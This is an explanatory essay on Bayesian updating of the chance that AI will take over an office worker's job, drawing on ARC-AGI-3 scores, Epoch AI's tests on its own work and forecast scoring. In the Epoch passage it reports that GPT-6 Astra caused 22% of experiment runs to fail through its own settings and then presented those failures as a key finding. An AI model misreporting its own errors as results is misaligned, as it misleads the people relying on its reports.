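ARC-AGI-3 looks like a good test of learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize confirmed the 100% score, and it had measured human performance on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The test's main weakness as evidence about jobs, which ARC Prize itself points out, is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while most work is messier.

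The next check is to imagine the opposite result, with every model still scoring under 5% in November. A reader who would have taken that as a sign that their job was safe can't now dismiss the 100% as a score on some video games, though one who would have dismissed the low score should dismiss the 100% too.

### From 20% to 33%, or to 25%

An office worker who last heard about ARC-AGI-3 in March might give a 20% chance that AI will do most of their work within three years. The easiest way to update this estimate is to use odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. Here the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

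The reader's new odds that AI will do most of their work are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI will do most of their work, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI won't.

All the ratios below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose the reader thinks a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's had a 60% chance of arriving by November if AI is going to take over most of their work, and a 30% chance otherwise. The ratio is 2:

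0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 33%

If the reader's job is mostly a matter of vague requests and difficult clients, the games may say little about it. The two chances might then be 65% and 50%, for a ratio of 1.3:

0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325, and 0.325 ÷ (1 + 0.325) = 25%

Early reactions to the model give some reason to prefer the lower ratio. TecStudio reports complaints that it interrupts long tasks with strange questions and repeats steps. It also reports that the model scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on one coding index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative feedback and says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. But annoyed users may be more likely to post, so these reactions don't show how often the model fails.

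### An update the other way

Also in November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in an October round of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against that standard. But the work on every task in that round would have needed rejecting or revising if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text other models could produce that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, an error that an employer would still need someone to spot.

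The method has strengths that ARC-AGI-3 lacks, since the tasks are real and the standard is the one Epoch's staff have to meet. But it covers only one unusual workplace, and the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders were also judging whether AI could replace people like them, which could have made them strict.

Suppose the chance that every model would fail in November was 72% if AI will do most of the reader's work within three years, and 90% if it won't. Seeing them all fail then multiplies the reader's odds by 0.72 ÷ 0.9, or 0.8. A reader whose estimate had risen to 33% lowers it to 29%, and one whose estimate had risen to 25% lowers it to 21%.

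The failure lowers the estimate only slightly, from 20% to 17%, because the deadline is three years away. Models could easily fail in 2026 and still do most of the reader's work by 2029. A pass would have been much stronger evidence, raising the estimate to 41%. The chance of a pass was 28% if models will do most of that work by 2029 and 10% if they won't, a ratio of 2.8.

The reader can also use these numbers to check for bias. Before seeing the result, the reader should have given a failure an 86% chance and a pass a 14% chance. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by those chances, is 20%, the same as the reader's original estimate. Someone who would lower their estimate whatever the result, or raise it whatever the result, has made a mistake.

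Epoch's choice of tasks makes the ratio harder to set. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. A reader who thinks this matters a lot might use a ratio of 0.95, while one whose own job resembles Epoch's might give the failure more weight and use 0.7.

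### Which ratio matters most

The table shows the reader's final estimate for each pair of illustrative ratios, always starting from 20%:

| Ratio for ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch ratio 0.7 | Epoch ratio 0.8 | Epoch ratio 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 19% | 21% | 24% |
| 2 | 26% | 29% | 32% |

Over these ranges, changing the ratio for ARC-AGI-3 moves the estimate most, by about eight percentage points, compared with five or six for Epoch's ratio. The reader would therefore do best to think about how much learning unfamiliar games has in common with their job. Epoch's ratio would matter more if its range were wider, such as 0.5 to 0.95.

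The starting estimate matters more than either likelihood ratio. With ratios of 2 and 0.8, someone who began at 10% ends at 15%, and someone who began at 40% ends at 52%. If two colleagues disagree about their future after reading the same news, they probably disagreed before reading it.

The reader should ask what to do only after making the estimate. The estimate shouldn't fall because retraining seems hopeless, or rise because the reader has found a good course. The decision may not need a precise number. Spending a few evenings learning to use AI tools could be worthwhile whether the estimate is 19% or 32%, and quitting a good job might be unwise in either case.

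### Forecasts that can fail

In February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some tasks to AI and forecast when it would manage them. According to Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, Ho gave AI a 5% chance of being able to analyse data and write a publishable article about it before 2027, and an even chance by about the start of 2029. A task counts as complete only if Ho would want to use the result. The dates and the definition make it hard to explain away a wrong forecast.

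A vaguer forecast is harder to score. In September, the AI critic Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). In Epoch's October round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones, which fits his forecast. But "loads" is too vague to show how few problems would have proved him wrong. A testable version would be a 70% chance that no model meets Epoch's standard on more than half of its November tasks by the end of June 2027. This version specifies the November tasks because Epoch may replace them.

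The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, would also work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI managed 2.5% of projects when the index came out and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The office worker could write, "If the best AI's score passes 50% by the end of 2027, I will raise my estimate to at least 40%."

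A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A reader who says 29% gets 0.50 if AI does come to do most of their work and 0.08 if it doesn't. One score is very little evidence of a reader's judgement, and three years is a long wait, so it is better to add ten or twenty questions that will settle within six months. Someone with no idea can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything, so a reader with a higher average would have done better to do the same.

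### Common failures

Some people change their standard after each result. For example, a sceptic might have called ARC-AGI-3 the real test of intelligence in March and a collection of toys in November. ARC Prize denies that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, but it hasn't changed its standard, because it said at the launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. It has also admitted that it was wrong to expect AI to need more moves than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in early 2027, so readers can decide now what a high score on it would mean.

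It is also a mistake to treat one failure as proof of a limit, because a failed test shows only how one model did under particular conditions, and both can change within months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in finding settings that raised the score, but a model that lacked the ability wouldn't have solved the game under any settings.

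It's easy to count one result twice without noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% and 100% come from the same model on the same test. If the office worker multiplied the odds by 2 for each score, they would go from 0.25 to 1, and the estimate from 20% to 50%. News stories can cause the same error. TecStudio took much of its article from Wccftech, so a person who reads both has mostly read one report. Someone who had already updated on GPT-6 Astra in September should also change their estimate much less in November, when the standard score rose only from 62.7% to 70.3%. A reader who uses the user complaints to choose a ratio for ARC-AGI-3 shouldn't count them again as separate evidence.

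Anxiety is the hardest of these to set aside. A person who lies awake after reading a headline may feel that the danger has grown, but the feeling mostly reflects how bad it would be to lose a career, which is the same whether the chance is 20% or 50%. Relief after a reassuring article is equally poor evidence. Still, an anxious person has sometimes noticed something real, such as a manager who has stopped replacing staff who leave. They should then write down what they noticed and give it its own likelihood ratio.
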